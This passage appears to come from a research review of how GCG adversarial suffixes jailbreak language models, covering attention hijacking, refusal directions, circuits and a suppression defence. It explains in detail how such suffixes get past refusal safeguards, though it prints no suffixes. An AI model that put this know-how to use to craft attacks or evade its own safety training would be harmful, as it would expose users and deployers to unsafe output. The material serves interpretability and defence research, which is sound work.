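To test whether the suffix only made the model begin with "Sure", Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an affirmative opening into the reply themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail.

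The reverse intervention used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a successful suffix and the other a failed one. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed jailbreaks work. Most of the suffix's effect is therefore present at these tokens before the model writes its first word.

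The vectors at the request's tokens don't depend on later text, so adding a suffix leaves them unchanged. The suffix can still change how much of their information reaches the template tokens.

To measure this, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into contributions from each part of the prompt. If $Y_T$ is the contribution from part $T$ and $Y$ is the total, the dominance score is

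$$D_T=\frac{Y_T\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the parts add up to one. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0) and their scores are 0.75 and 0.25.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and handwritten jailbreaks on 30 requests. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind, and the request's share was unusually low. They call this effect hijacking.

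Suffixes with greater dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. Across 100 suffixes for Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62 at layer 21. The first and last layers of Gemma 2 showed no such relationship.

The correlations are moderate, so a suffix's universality must also depend on other properties. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 1,200 suffixes came from 300 searches, with many taken from intermediate steps, and suffixes from the same search are likely to resemble each other.

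### Suppressing the hijacking

If the hijacking causes the jailbreak, reducing it should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues took all the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, selected the 1% with the highest attention weights, and shrank them to a tenth of their size. The method works without identifying which part of a message is a suffix, so it can run on every prompt. They tested it on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% were successful jailbreaks, and used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check for damage to general knowledge.

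| Model | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

Selecting prompts that had already succeeded can't explain the fall in attack success, because the models always chose the most probable next token and would have given the same replies again if unchanged. But shrinking any strong contributions might disrupt a finely tuned suffix. A test that shrank equally strong contributions from elsewhere in the prompt would help rule this out. The suffixes were also optimised for the unprotected models, so the results provide little evidence about attacks designed with the defence in mind.

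It is also unclear whether a suffix works by adding something that promotes compliance or by crowding out the request. Attention weights add up to one, so blocking attention to the suffix shifts its share to other tokens, including the request. Suppression avoids this direct transfer, but the request still makes up a larger part of what remains. A better test would be to shrink the request's contribution with no suffix present. If the model then complied, that would show that crowding out the request is enough to cause compliance.

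### Including the suffixes that fail

Studying only successful suffixes can be misleading, because failed ones may have the same properties. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, avoided this by keeping every suffix, whether or not it worked. On each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

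A suffix's "push", or how far it lowered the activation along the refusal direction, predicted success better than its other measured properties. With the other measures at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and 37 on Llama-2-7B. Changes perpendicular to the refusal direction had smaller effects, which were positive on two models and negative on the other two. The least successful suffixes barely lowered the activation along the refusal direction, so the push is not just a result of adding optimised text.

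A large push could still be a sign of compliance instead of its cause, because a model that is about to comply for any reason will usually have a low activation along a direction chosen because it controls refusal. Ball and colleagues also reworded requests to change how strongly they activated the direction. Requests with higher activations were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen-2.5-3B and −0.18 on Llama-3.2-1B.

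The dominance score is less open to this objection. When Ben-Tov and colleagues measured it only on prompts that the model refused, suffixes that worked on more of the other requests still had higher scores, so compliance with the prompt can't have produced the difference.

### More than one internal route

GCG scores a suffix only by how likely it makes the target text, so different suffixes could produce that text through different computations inside the model.

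*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) puts the optimised tokens before the request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 35% of these prefixes worked, compared with 40% of suffixes. In the successful cases, the target reply's tokens attended more to the request than to the prefix at most layers, the opposite of the usual pattern with suffixes. A GCG jailbreak can therefore work without low attention to the request. Because a prefix comes before the request, it can change the request's vectors, which a suffix can't do. Stopping the request's tokens from attending to the prefix would show whether the prefix works by altering those vectors.

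In the knockout experiment, blocking the path through the template tokens stopped almost all the jailbreaks, so few suffixes seem to work without those tokens. But several mechanisms could still use that path.

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, searched Llama-2-7B-Chat for circuits, small sets of internal connections that could reproduce the start of a compliant reply. They fitted some circuits to the reply's first token and others to its first three, using 5% of the model's 1.6 million connections. They then removed a circuit while the model produced the first token, and let the full model write the rest. On one set of 50 jailbreak prompts, the model refused 80% of the time when they removed a three-token circuit, 54% when they removed a one-token circuit, and 30% when they instead used a random first token. On a second set, about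 hacking and theft, the figures were 48%, 36% and 28%.

The most important parts of these circuits drew on the system prompt, the request and the suffix together, so the suffix had not simply replaced the request. But there is limited evidence that these particular circuits cause compliance. When the model wrote a whole reply without these connections, it produced nonsense, so removing them does general damage. Removing an equal number of random connections would be a better comparison than a random first token.

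Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although steering along any of them has a similar effect on how often the model refuses. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This might explain why an earlier study cited by Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes barely changed the representation of harmfulness. Restoring one direction at a time with the suffix present would show which directions a given suffix depends on suppressing.

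### Meaningful features or noise

Researchers had a similar debate about image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes classifiers' errors on slightly altered images to patterns that help predict the right label but are fragile and meaningless to people. A suffix might likewise contain patterns that the model uses in ordinary text, or it might be noise that disrupts refusal.

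Arditi and colleagues' random suffixes left the refusal direction active, which is evidence against the simplest version of the noise explanation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares lists of the SAE latents that suffixes and random text activate most strongly, dividing the number of latents on both lists by the number on either. This overlap averaged 0.36 for suffixes from different models and 0.09 for suffixes and random text. With ten latents per list, this would mean sharing about five instead of one or two. Some of the shared latents may only detect code fragments or mixed languages, so the overlap doesn't show that these latents cause the jailbreak.

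*Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) examines suffixes made from harmless datasets and consisting of optimised embeddings rather than real tokens. On Llama-2-7B, the representation of a request followed by one suffix had a correlation of 0.78 with that of the suffix alone. With a suffix made from poems, the combined representation had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the request alone. This suggests that some suffixes add a strong pattern of their own to the combined representation, while others barely change the representation of the request.

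Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, went further by naming the directions that suffixes change and intervening on them. They had language models write stories that contrasted a concept with its opposite, then subtracted the average activations for one from those for the other. This gave them directions for 1,036 concept pairs. On Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, suffixes moved the activation at the last template token towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure.

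With so many directions, some will change a lot by chance or because they resemble the one that matters. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore steered the models against the changed directions and compared the results with steering along random ones. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how harmful and useful the replies were.

| Model | No steering | Random directions | Changed directions |
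|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

On Qwen3-8B, random steering produced about a third of the total reduction, so general disruption could account for part of the effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, random steering had almost no effect. Steering against the changed directions did not make the models refuse ordinary requests more often. These results favour the view that suffixes act through meaningful features, because the directions came from ordinary stories and opposing them weakened the jailbreaks. They don't identify the exact features, since a nearby direction could produce the same readings.

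### Larger and newer models

The strongest causal evidence comes from knockout and patching experiments, which Ben-Tov and colleagues ran only on Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models they tested. Suppression worked least well on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest. According to *SALSA* (2026), 1,274 of the 1,686 usable suffixes in their public collection also come from Gemma 2 2B.

The refusal direction itself has broader support. Arditi and colleagues found it in models with up to 72 billion parameters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) recomputes it for Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, and checks it by steering with it and removing it. But even if a large model has a refusal direction, suffixes may not affect it in the same way.

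*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that suffixes worked less often on larger models, and suggests that these models represent refusal differently. The search may instead have been less effective on them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could take suffixes that work on a large open model and block their path to the template tokens. If the jailbreaks still worked, the suffixes would be acting through a different route in that model.
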